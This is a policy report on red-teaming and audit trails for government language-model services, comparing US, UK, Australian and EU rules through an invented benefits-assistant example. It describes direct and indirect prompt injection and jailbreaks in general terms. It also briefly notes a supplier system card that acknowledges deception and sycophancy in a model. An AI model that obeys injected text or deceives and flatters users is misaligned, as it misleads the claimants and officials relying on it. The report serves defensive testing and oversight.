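# Red-teaming and audit trails for government language models: how to test, record and review them under national guidance

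## What red-teaming and audit trails are, and what each can show

A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in answer to a prompt, which is a question or instruction. Governments use LLMs to draft documents, answer the public and support decisions. Red-teaming and audit trails help keep that use accountable. Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail in ways that matter. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of a system's events, changes and approvals, complete enough to reconstruct what happened and identify who was responsible.

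Red-teaming and audit trails are both older than LLMs, but the systems being tested have changed. A web form accepts a date or a reference number and rejects anything else, while an LLM accepts any sentence and may answer the same one differently the next time. Testers therefore can't try every input in advance or assume that repeating an input will produce the same answer.

### How widely governments use these systems

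The newest official count comes from the United States, where agencies must report their uses of AI each year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. The 2025 inventory, which OMB last updated on April 14, 2026, lists 3,611 use cases, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half of them, 1,818, had reached pilot or full deployment, according to figures in Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

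The growth rate of reported AI uses depends on the 2024 baseline. Government Executive measured a 105% rise from 1,757 uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank study of the same inventory, reports a 69% rise, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. Some of the growth comes from changes in what agencies report. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop, for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the agency had begun to list research uses it previously left out.

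Those totals cover all kinds of AI. The best official US figures for generative AI, which includes LLMs, are a year older and come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports that all AI use cases at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, while generative AI use cases rose from 32 to 282. Of those 282, 61% were for internal support, such as improving written communications and finding information, and 15% were for government services. Eighty-four of the 282 had not gone beyond a written statement of need.

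A use case may be one team's tool or a chatbot for a whole department, so the counts are a poor guide to how many people are involved. The counts are also too low, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify their everyday commercial products together instead of listing each use, and the inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The number of employees with access gives a better sense of scale. An OMB official said, in remarks reported by FedScoop, that in 2025 more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had deployed at least one major chatbot to 10,000 employees or more.

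Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 uses as high-impact AI, the US term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. One is a voice bot for call centres at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the risk information OMB requires. Agencies may have tested these systems without publishing the paperwork, but outsiders have no way to tell whether they did.

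Data from other countries are similar but less recent. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed 36 member countries, excluding the United States and Germany, about 2023 and 2024. Its report, *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), found that 64% of them used generative AI in government for at least one purpose. The most common use, in 20 countries, was helping civil servants with drafting and searching. Fewer countries (13) used it to support the design and delivery of public services, mostly at an early stage. One exception is Iceland's chatbot, Askur, which handles 90% of citizens' correspondence through the government's central portal.

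### The model and the deployed system

An LLM writes its answer one small piece of text at a time. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. On its own the model has no access to a citizen's file or to last month's change in a benefit rule, so a department has to build a system around it that supplies this information.

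The benefits assistant, an invented example, is a public chat service that a social security department runs. When someone asks how much she can earn before losing housing support, a search program finds the relevant passages of official guidance and gives them to the model with her question, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before the question and passages, the model receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the department wrote and the public does not see. Filters check what goes in and what comes out. The assistant can also look up the status of a claim in the department's database, which makes it an agent, a system in which the model takes actions through tools. It handles 40,000 conversations a day of about eight turns each, where a turn is one message and its reply. Staff could not read anywhere near all of these roughly 320,000 daily replies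 before they go out.

The deployed system is the model together with its instructions, documents, filters, tools and users. The deploying department is the public body that puts the system to use and answers for it. The supplier is the company that provides the model or the product built on it, including resellers and integrators. Often the department never holds the model and instead sends text to the supplier's computers over a network. Guidance for that arrangement comes from national AI institutes, which are central government bodies that evaluate AI, such as the US CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and Japan's AI Safety Institute. The Japanese institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) advises testing the system as a whole, because a secure and well-tested external model does not guarantee the security of what a department builds on it.

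A model that passed every test its supplier ran may still give wrong answers once it is put behind the benefits assistant. The assistant may give out a 2023 income limit because nobody removed the old page from the document store, or report the status of the wrong claim because the lookup tool matches people by surname and date of birth. A test of the model alone would miss both faults because it doesn't include the document store or the lookup tool.

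Documents can contain attacks as well as errors. In a prompt injection, text the system reads, such as a document or web page, works as an instruction to the model. Someone who can add a sentence to a page the assistant retrieves can try to steer the answers other people receive. The Japan AI Safety Institute calls this indirect prompt injection. In the direct form, the attacker types the instruction into the chat. The ordinary users the service is meant for can also be difficult to answer correctly. A man who describes his household over six messages and corrects himself twice sets a harder task than someone who asks a single clear question.

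### What red-teaming is

Red-teaming takes its name from early nineteenth-century Prussian war games, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American planners used red for the Soviet side in Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up teams to probe the security of classified computer systems, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025).

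To red-team an LLM, a tester usually starts by picking a failure that matters, such as a benefits assistant disclosing one claimant's details to another. She writes a prompt that might cause it, reads the reply and adjusts her next attempt. She may play an attacker using a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, or a careless user who pastes in a neighbour's letter. Programs can send thousands of such prompts, and an automated judge, usually another language model, classifies each attempt as a success or failure. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produced the failure being tested for.

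The Japan AI Safety Institute defines red-teaming as testing only from an attacker's point of view. This is too narrow for a public service, because most people who trigger a failure in the benefits assistant will mean no harm.

Departments already buy several kinds of test that resemble red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Five hundred eligibility questions with known answers would measure how often the assistant is right and allow a fair comparison of two models, but the questions don't change, whereas a red-teamer follows up a weakness when one appears. A penetration tester looks for a way into networks and software, such as a flaw in the web server that lets an outsider reach the claims database. A red-teamer checks whether the assistant will hand over the claim to someone who says she is the claimant's daughter. The department needs both tests, and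 the Japan AI Safety Institute treats AI red-teaming as an extension of ordinary security testing, because an AI system is still an information system. An audit compares what an organisation did with what a rule or standard requires. The auditor may never use the system, and may spend most of the time on red-team reports and the audit trail.

There is some dispute over how broadly to define red-teaming. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in models, and that it should be an exercise in critical thinking that begins before anything is built, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all. They draw on the history of the field and on security practice, but do not measure whether the broader exercise catches more. The benefits assistant's old page and faulty lookup support their narrower point that testers look at models and neglect the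 systems around them. The broader exercise is harder to measure, because a department cannot count challenged assumptions as easily as failed attempts.

A successful attack is strong evidence that the failure is possible in the version tested, but an unsuccessful one proves much less. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that an attack that fails once may succeed later, because the same input can produce different outputs, and that a red team works with limited time and money while real attackers may not face those limits. Suppose the benefits assistant fails in some way in one conversation in a thousand. A red team that holds 100 similar conversations has about a 90% chance of never seeing the failure (0.999 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.90). At 40,000 conversations a day, the public would meet it about 40 times a day.

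### What an audit trail is

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) security glossary describes an *audit trail* essentially as a chronological record from which a reviewer can reconstruct and examine the events around an operation, from start to result. For LLMs, this leaves out human decisions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds who approved a change or waived a control, for what reason and within what limits. The paper also calls for the trail to be tamper-evident, so that any later alteration of an entry shows.

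Ojewale and colleagues explain the need for audit trails with an imagined bank. Its chatbot answers mortgage questions, a customer follows the advice, and the bank's underwriters later tell him the product was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model was running that day, with which instructions and settings, who had approved it, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. In many organisations, they write, those facts are scattered across developers' tools, configuration files and email threads. The department would face the same questions if a claimant said the benefits assistant had told her not to report a part-time job. It would also want to know which page of guidance the search program had retrieved.

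The logs that engineers already keep may not amount to an audit trail. A debugging log helps a developer find out why the software crashed or slowed down, and it may hold thousands of error messages without recording which official agreed to switch models. NIST describes an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. An audit trail differs mainly in that it must be sufficient to reconstruct what happened. Logs become a trail when someone can follow one conversation through them to the model version that produced it, and from there to the person who approved that version. Published descriptions of a model, often known as model cards, can't replace this trail because they describe the model only at a single release.

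The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) defines a federal record in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026). Information qualifies if an agency made or received it in the course of public business and preserved it, or ought to, as evidence of what the agency did or for the value of the information. Keeping an audit trail inside an AI system does not by itself meet that test. In one of NARA's examples, an agency logs everything its employees do on an AI platform, then extracts one employee's log to investigate possible misuse. The extract becomes a federal record, even though its text is unchanged, and the agency may destroy it only under an approved schedule.

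Even a well-engineered audit trail gives only the order of events, and Ojewale and colleagues are clear that order does not establish cause. If complaints about the benefits assistant double in the week after a new system prompt, the trail will show that one followed the other, but someone still has to find out whether the prompt caused the increase. There is also little evidence for the method so far. Both of the paper's cases are scenarios, and its software is a small proof of concept. The software shows that a team can build such a trail with modest effort, but the paper leaves open whether investigators reach better conclusions with one.

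### How the two fit together

Red-teaming can uncover a possible failure, and the audit trail can then show whether it has happened in real use. Suppose a red-teamer finds that the benefits assistant gives an out-of-date income limit whenever a user mentions the previous tax year. The department can fix that, but it will also want to know how many people have already had the wrong figure. It can find out only from the trail, which must have kept enough of each conversation to search. A complaint that the trail confirms also makes an excellent test for the next red-teaming exercise, because the failure has already happened to a real person.

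An audit trail can also show when a red-team result may be out of date. The result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. If the supplier updates the model a month later, or an editor replaces forty pages of guidance, the report describes a system that no longer exists. A department with an audit trail can see the change and decide whether to test again. Without one, it may keep citing the old result without knowing that the system has changed.

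Governments write national playbooks to set out who tests, when, against what, and what they must write down, but the documents cover these points unevenly. The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (UK Government, 2025) is based on ten principles. It recommends that departments test chatbots fully before deployment, check the live tools regularly and give users a way to report problems, because no human can review the answers in real time. The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide is closer to a manual, with fifteen steps from the decision to set up a red team to the follow-up after repairs, including one for record-keeping. It is mainly for companies that develop and provide AI systems, though a department buying one can also use it.

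Binding requirements are less common than guidance. Of the 36 countries in the OECD survey, 14 required a risk assessment before deployment and 11 carried out audits afterwards.

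## Which government systems must be tested and recorded

A department's duties to test an LLM and keep records of it depend mostly on how people will use its answers. US, UK and EU rules are all stricter when an official uses a model to help decide who keeps a disability payment than when an official uses the same model to tidy up a memo. So a department should start by writing down, in a sentence or two, what the system will produce, who will act on it and what could happen to a member of the public when it is wrong.

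With that description, the department can look up the risk class and see whether an exemption applies. It then has to check the legal status of each document it relies on, because official guidance often uses the word "must" for requirements that nobody enforces. General laws on data protection, equality and public records apply whatever the AI rules require.

Countries can be compared by whether their rules are binding, name red-teaming, and require logs. Rules seldom do all three. The US memo is binding but doesn't mention red-teaming, while a non-binding UK operating model sets out how much red-teaming each class of system needs.

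### United States

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), an OMB memo usually called M-25-21, directs federal agencies to adopt AI faster and to apply a set of minimum practices to high-impact uses. The director of OMB signed it on April 3, 2025. It covers executive agencies, including independent regulators, but not AI inside national security systems. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices. Other OMB memos add to it, including M-26-04 on what agencies must ask of LLM suppliers.

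An agency must judge whether a use is high-impact by how far a decision rests on the AI's output and how much the decision matters for someone's rights or safety. The effect can be legal, material, binding or significant. Human review doesn't exempt a use. If a caseworker signs every refusal but relies mainly on a model's summary of the file, the summary can still be a principal basis for the refusal. A tool that only formats the letter after the caseworker has decided would probably not be high-impact, even though the letter is about someone's income.

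Vought also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The broad benefits category covers people's ability to apply for critical federal services, decisions on their requests and continued eligibility, fraud detection, and penalties. An agency that thinks a listed use is not high-impact must give its reasons in writing to its Chief AI Officer, a senior official every agency must appoint, and publish a summary. Outsiders can check the summary, but it is written by the agency that benefits from the lighter requirements.

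For a high-impact use, the agency must test before deployment, in a way that reflects the outcomes it expects in the real world, and prepare plans to reduce the risks. Many agencies will have no access to the supplier's source code, model or data, but they must still test. The memo suggests, for example, that the agency query the service and observe the outputs, or give the supplier evaluation data and get the results back.

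Querying the service is much better for red-teaming than sending test data to the supplier, because the tester sees each reply and can change her next attempt. Querying can also cover the department's own documents and filters, which the supplier may not have. Vought also advises agencies in the memo to make sure that suppliers do not train their systems on known test data, and this is harder to establish once the supplier has the questions.

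M-25-21 does not require agencies to red-team. The memo lists deliberate manipulation of AI as a source of risk, so an agency that ignored attackers altogether would have trouble defending its tests. But an agency that ran 500 fixed questions and wrote up the results could reasonably say it had done pre-deployment testing. An agency could also test too little of the system, because the requirements apply to functions that implement or rely on AI, not to the whole information system around them. On a narrow reading, it could check the benefits assistant's answers and leave out its faulty lookup tool.

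The record-keeping duties are mostly about decisions. Before deployment the agency must complete an impact assessment that covers:

- the purpose of the system and its expected benefit
- the quality of the data and the capability of the model
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- costs, and a schedule for reassessment

Someone in the agency who had no part in the development must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments and sign. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, document it properly and, "where possible", develop processes that make this monitoring traceable.

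None of this requires agencies to keep prompts and replies. M-25-21 requires much of the approval record in an audit trail but largely leaves the record of system events to the agency. Yet some of the other minimum practices are hard to carry out without records of prompts and replies. For example, agencies must offer people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal. If a claimant says the system misled her, a reviewer can't do much without a record of its replies.

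#### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified them. Where possible, people must be able to opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The memo sets no numerical limit on scale or duration, so an agency could greatly expand or extend a pilot without clearly breaking the rule. Requiring a named official to certify the pilot and the agency to track the certification centrally is probably a better check than the wording about scale.

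The Chief AI Officer can also waive one or more of the practices for a particular system. To do so, the officer must find in writing, after a risk assessment specific to that system, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede the agency's essential work. The officer can't delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking it. Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver, as far as law and policy allow.

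An agency must safely discontinue a high-impact AI function that doesn't meet the minimum practices, unless it has a waiver or exemption. Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document compliance. There is little good public evidence of how far they had complied by then. The gaps in risk information that Brookings found come from the 2025 inventory, which OMB last updated 11 days after the deadline, and some agencies may have filled them since. Where a gap did reflect a missing practice, the memo required the agency to get a waiver or discontinue the function.

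Enforcement rests largely with OMB. Vought states that the memo creates no rights or obligations for the public, so it gives a claimant little to rely on if an agency does not comply.

### United Kingdom

The UK has more guidance than the United States but fewer AI-specific rules that bind departments. Four documents are relevant, and they differ in official status.

The AI Playbook is official government guidance published in February 2025. Its firmest instructions mostly refer to duties set out elsewhere. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), central departments must publish details of the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making. A new service must comply with the government's Secure by Design principles before it goes live. Data protection law requires a department to consult the Information Commissioner's Office before processing data if it can't sufficiently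 reduce a high risk to people's data rights.

Under UK Government guidance, any update to an AI system must go through quantitative testing and validation as part of change control. The Playbook describes red-teaming in a case study of GOV.UK Chat, the government's website assistant, where security specialists looked for weaknesses, but the case study doesn't oblige anyone else to do the same. The Playbook also advises departments to log every prompt sent to a model and audit the logs for prompt injection. A department that followed only this advice would have no record of how the assistant answered claimants' questions. For models accessed over a network, the Playbook goes further and suggests logging all interactions.

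The Playbook rates a direct prompt injection against a chatbot on a government website, such as the benefits assistant, as highly likely. It advises against launching such a chatbot unless that risk is acceptable for the particular use.

The newest official document is the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which the government published on 8 September. A project team using it lists what could go wrong, scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and multiplies the two scores. If the team thinks an out-of-date income limit is almost certain to reach somebody (5) and would do moderate harm (3), the risk scores 15 out of 25. The team then compares that score with the level of risk its board has agreed to accept.

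The toolkit lists red-teaming by outside experts independent of the project team as one way to treat such a risk. Oddly, it puts this under poor accuracy and performance, while its entry for security lists technical measures such as authentication and rate limits. It also suggests logging the system's processes, outcomes and impacts so that others can audit them. But these measures are only illustrative, so a department could follow the toolkit without adopting any of them.

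A network of testers from across government developed the AI Testing Framework after a workshop in March 2025 and released a beta version in June, according to *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (CDDO, 2025), a post on the Central Digital and Data Office blog. Departments may adapt the framework to their needs. In its text, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, Boban (2025) calls it a living tool and "not a checklist or a rigid standard".

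The framework is more useful as working guidance than that status suggests. Boban, who chairs the testers' network, distinguishes testing the whole system from evaluating the model inside it. One of the framework's nine modules covers robustness and attacks, and its advice on generative AI includes trying adversarial prompts. The pre-launch checks include audit logging. The framework also calls for retesting whenever the model, data or surrounding software changes, and suggests that high-risk systems may need an external audit before deployment.

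#### The four risk tiers

CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (May 2026), a reference operating model, gives the most specific UK instructions. It sorts uses into four tiers, from R1 to R4, and each tier requires more demanding testing than the one before.

R1 covers low-stakes work, such as searching non-personal content, and requires only basic evaluation and usage logs. R2 covers drafting assistants and non-binding guidance, and adds "red-team lite", a screen for bias and alerts when performance drifts. R3 includes benefits triage and advice to citizens with real consequences, and requires comprehensive red-teaming, tests for prompt injection, formal validation and a human in the loop. R4 covers decisions with legal or safety consequences, statutory functions and vulnerable groups, and requires independent assurance, an external audit, full traceability and recertification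 every quarter.

CDDO also gives minimum scores for each tier. An R3 system should get at least 92% of answers right on a prepared test set and make unsupported claims on no more than 2% of representative prompts. These scores are demanding for a chatbot, but they still allow many errors in a large service. If the public's questions resembled the test prompts, the benefits assistant could make unsupported claims in 6,400 of its 320,000 daily replies and still meet the 2% limit.

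The operating model is written like a rulebook. It sets seven "mandatory commitments" for every AI service in the UK public sector, including a named owner, a decision log and a single pack of evidence, and it forbids unrecorded updates at every tier. Its official standing is much weaker than this wording suggests. It is listed as a resource on CDDO's *AI Technology Enablement*, a page marked as an alpha version and "not an official GOV.UK page", with content subject to change. The model also has inconsistencies, as one would expect in a draft. For example, its list of tiers includes quarterly certification only at R4, while its list of evidence for live services includes it at both R3 and R4.

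A department would still do well to use the tiers, because no other UK document here states as plainly how much red-teaming is enough for each system. But it shouldn't describe them to an auditor or a court as government policy.

### Australia

Australia's AI technical standard for government is more explicit about records than the other non-EU documents. Criterion 9, under *Statement 4* on AI auditing, requires agencies to provide end-to-end auditability, meaning the ability to trace and inspect decisions and processes throughout a system's life cycle.

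For this criterion, the standard suggests logging changes to the system's operation or performance, who made each change, under what authority and why, and the system's version. This is close to the definition of an audit trail proposed by Ojewale and colleagues, which includes both human decisions and technical events. The standard also suggests that agencies review the logs and keep auditors free of conflicts of interest.

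The criterion makes auditability compulsory, but the contents of the log are only suggestions, and one of them is "enabling or disabling" the capture of inputs and outputs. An agency could therefore keep a complete history of its model versions but no record of conversations. If a claimant got bad advice, the agency could show which version was running but not what the advice was.

The word "must" in Criterion 9 means that an agency has to meet the criterion to conform to the standard. Whether the agency is required to conform depends on the law, policy or contract that applies the standard to it. The agency's lawyers should identify that source before anyone describes auditability as a legal obligation.

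### European Union

The EU's AI Act is legislation, so its duties bind public bodies directly once they apply. The heaviest duties fall on high-risk systems. Annex III lists eight areas in which a system's use can make it high-risk, including access to essential public services.

Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls. The provider is roughly the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. Article 26 places a matching duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep their logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

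Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications and that support monitoring after launch, but for most systems it doesn't specify which fields to record. It prescribes minimum content only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance. A department with an LLM therefore has to work out for itself what its logs must contain for someone to spot a risky answer. For the benefits assistant, timestamps and error codes plainly wouldn't be enough.

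The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against predefined measures and thresholds before the systems go into service, and to make them resilient to attack. It doesn't explicitly require red-teaming for these systems. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must do adversarial testing, and the Act gives red-teaming as an example.

These rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in June the European Parliament adopted a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) reports that the resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, also says the Act will take full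 effect in 2028. The Article 50 duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026, as planned.

The delay changes the timetable more than the substance. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the amendments are largely cosmetic and only delay its requirements. Whether or not a department shares her view of the Act, it should expect to need the logs, and building them into a system in 2026 is much cheaper than adding them to a running service in late 2027.

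The Act as published in 2024 gave providers and deployers until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems for public authorities comply. A department with an older system should check the transitional rules in the amended text.

### The rules side by side

| Place | Document | Binding? | Names red-teaming? | Requires logs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Vought, M-25-21 | Yes, on executive agencies | No, but requires testing before high-impact use | No duty to log conversations; assessments, approvals and waivers must be on record |
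| UK | UK Government, AI Playbook | Guidance that points to some binding duties | In a case study | Advises logging and auditing all prompts |
| UK | *AI Risk Management Toolkit* | No, official guidance | Yes, as an option | Suggests logging for audit |
| UK | Boban, Testing Framework | No, departments may adapt it | Covers adversarial testing | Audit logging is a check before launch |
| UK | CDDO, operating model | No, despite its "mandatory" wording | Yes, from R2 upwards | Usage logs at R1, rising to full traceability at R4 |
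| Australia | *Statement 4*, Criterion 9 | "Must" within the standard; legal force depends on the instrument that applies it | No | Auditability required, log contents suggested |
| EU | AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | No, but requires testing | Yes, automatic event logs |

### Where the benefits assistant falls

All of these rules are hard to apply to the benefits assistant because it gives advice, while officials decide claims. It tells claimants how much they can earn and reports the status of their claims.

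Treating the assistant as high-impact is the safer course for a US agency. The agency could argue on those facts that the assistant is not high-impact, since no agency decision rests on its replies, but claimants act on them. A woman who is wrongly told that she earns too much for housing support may never apply, and the benefits category that is presumed high-impact includes the ability to apply. The Department of Veterans Affairs has classed a comparable service, a call-centre voice bot, as high-impact. An agency that does the same must test the assistant before launch, complete the impact assessment, monitor it and arrange for human review. If the agency decides the assistant is not high-impact, it must record why and publish a summary, but the memo does not require it to test. At 40,000 conversations a day, the service is too large to be treated as a pilot.

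In the UK, no AI-specific rule requires the department to red-team the assistant or keep its conversations. The department must meet data protection law and the Secure by Design principles, and it should settle early whether the assistant needs an ATRS record. Of the tiers, R3 fits best because it mentions advice to citizens with real consequences, which include money for rent, while R2 mentions non-binding guidance. R3 calls for comprehensive red-teaming, prompt-injection tests and a defined route of appeal. A cautious department might choose R4, because that tier covers vulnerable groups and many people who ask about benefits are ill, in debt or close to losing their homes.

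Under the EU AI Act, the answer depends on what the department intends the system to do. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An assistant that only explains published rules probably falls outside Annex III. The department would have to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, under Article 50, but the Act would not require it to keep logs. An assistant that takes a household's details and tells the claimant whether she qualifies comes much closer to evaluating eligibility. If it is high-risk, the logging duties apply from 2 December 2027. A department that had the assistant built and runs it under its own name may well be both its provider and its deployer. It would then have both sets of duties and couldn't leave the logs to the company that supplies the model.

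Now suppose the department lets the assistant close a claim automatically when someone reports earnings above the limit. This removes most of the doubt about how to classify it. The use is high-impact in the United States, because the output is now the basis for ending a payment, and high-risk in the EU, because the system revokes a benefit. In the UK it has probably moved from R3 to R4. A software team could make this change in an afternoon by giving the model access to one more tool, and the public would see no difference in the chat window. The department should therefore repeat the classification whenever it gives the assistant a new tool or a new job, and record the result in the audit trail with the name of the official who decided it.

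## Dividing the work between supplier, department and national institute

No single organisation can test every part of a service like the benefits assistant. The supplier has access to the model and its training, while the department knows the benefit rules, the documents in the assistant's store and the people who will use it. A national AI institute employs specialists whom few departments could hire, and suppliers sometimes give it access that they refuse ordinary customers. A department should settle who will test what before it signs the contract, because much of this depends on the terms and it will have far less bargaining power afterwards.

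### Who can test what

A supplier that built the model can run it with its safeguards on and off, compare versions, and retrain it when a test reveals a fault. But it is badly placed to notice that the department's page on income limits is two years old, and it benefits from reporting good results. A supplier that only resells someone else's model may know little more about it than the department does.

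The department can test the whole system the way claimants will use it and check the answers against benefit law. If the assistant discloses one claimant's details to another, the department can restrict the lookup tool or add a filter the same day. But it usually can't find out why the model produced that reply, and it can't retrain the model.

National institutes mostly look for dangers that a model carries wherever people use it. The US institute, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). The new name is in keeping with President Trump's order of September 29, 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The institute's evaluations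 concentrate on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, so a model could do well on them and still tell a claimant the wrong income limit.

Testing for some failures requires knowledge from two organisations. A prompt injection hidden in a guidance page works partly because of how the model treats retrieved text, which the supplier can change, and partly because of who can edit the page, which the department controls. Each may assume the other has tested for it. The department should therefore keep a list of the failures it cares about, naming who tests for each one and who fixes it.

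### What US agencies must ask suppliers for

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) sets the minimum that a federal agency must ask for when it buys an LLM. OMB issued the memo on December 11, 2025 to carry out an executive order against ideological bias in government AI. The order says LLMs must be truthful and politically neutral, and OMB chose the memo's requests with those two principles in mind, so the requests are only incidentally useful for security testing.

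Every solicitation for an LLM must request four things:

- the acceptable use policy, in which the developer distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the benchmark scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles, which can be a general inbox

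An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, which OMB says might be the case for public-facing systems. The further items include the supplier's system-level prompts, the kinds of output its filters block, the methods and results of its bias tests, and the controls an agency can set itself. A supplier that did not develop the model may also have to say which filters, prompts or extra training it has added. The list of blocked outputs would be valuable for the benefits assistant, because a filter that blocks talk of violence could cut off a claimant who is explaining why she left home.

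Another optional item is the supplier's use of red-teaming, but only as a continuing check against biased output. A supplier could answer fully without mentioning prompt injection or leaks of personal data. OMB wants the extra requests to stay close to the two principles, so an agency that also wants security results should ask for them under its general buying rules.

OMB advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring suppliers to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Most agencies lose little by this, because they need to query the system rather than inspect its weights, and few have the staff or hardware to learn much from the weights. The advice would do more harm if suppliers stretched "sensitive technical data" to cover their red-team reports.

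Agencies often buy through resellers and integrators, and OMB accepts that these vendors may have less to disclose. How much the agency learns then depends on whether the developer will cooperate through the intermediary. The agency can easily find this out by asking for the documents before it chooses a vendor.

The memo lapses on December 11, 2027 unless OMB's director extends it, and a contract signed in 2026 may run well beyond that date. The agency should write the disclosure duties into the contract so that they still apply if the memo lapses. OMB also tells agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which supports termination for default if a vendor refuses to correct a failure to comply.

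### The dispute over supplier self-evaluation

Hickok (2026) argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, published on the legal site Lawfare, that M-26-04 leaves suppliers to evaluate themselves. The supplier writes the system card and runs the benchmarks, and OMB sets no minimum level of detail for either. Her main example is xAI's Grok. She writes that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, and that the card it published later acknowledged deception, sycophancy and political bias but gave no meaningful detail on what the company had done about them. The card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias".

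Hickok also objects that user feedback goes to the vendor, which then decides what to do about complaints against its own product. OMB has partly addressed this by telling agencies to set up processes for their own users to report bad outputs. Those processes would help a caseworker, but a claimant talking to the benefits assistant is not an agency user in the ordinary sense, so the department would have to build a separate way for claimants to report bad outputs.

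Hickok's criticism is too strong for new contracts. An agency awarding one has to follow both M-26-04 and the earlier memo it complements, M-25-22, which requires agencies to test what they buy. Her criticism is stronger for existing contracts. Under M-26-04, agencies need to amend these only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they use an option to extend. M-25-22 does not fill the gap, because it also applies to older contracts only when they are renewed or extended. She cites an 18-month contract for Grok that xAI signed in September 2025, which would run until about March 2027.

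Hickok rejects the usual argument for light documentation duties, which is that heavier ones add time and cost to procurement. She replies that AI can wrongly end someone's benefits, and that the more than 20 procurement professionals she interviewed all wanted meaningful transparency and robust evaluation. Their agreement is evidence that buyers feel they lack information, but it doesn't show how much documentation would be enough or what it would cost.

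There are other reasons to keep the paperwork light. Long questionnaires favour big suppliers with compliance departments, and resellers can't provide information that the developer won't share. Even an excellent model card doesn't cover the department's own documents or tools. Light documentation is therefore reasonable if the department tests the deployed system thoroughly. If it does little testing, Hickok's objection is correct, and nobody independent of the supplier has properly checked the system.

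### The contract terms a department needs

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, is the best official source of contract terms for testing. It applies to contracts resulting from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to renewals and extensions after that date. It does not cover national security systems or common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text.

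The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has been trying to write a standard clause for AI contracts. It published a draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), this version covered change management and performance standards and would take precedence over a seller's own commercial terms. Suppliers objected strongly. GSA's June 17 revision is narrower and covers the safeguarding of data within LLMs, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

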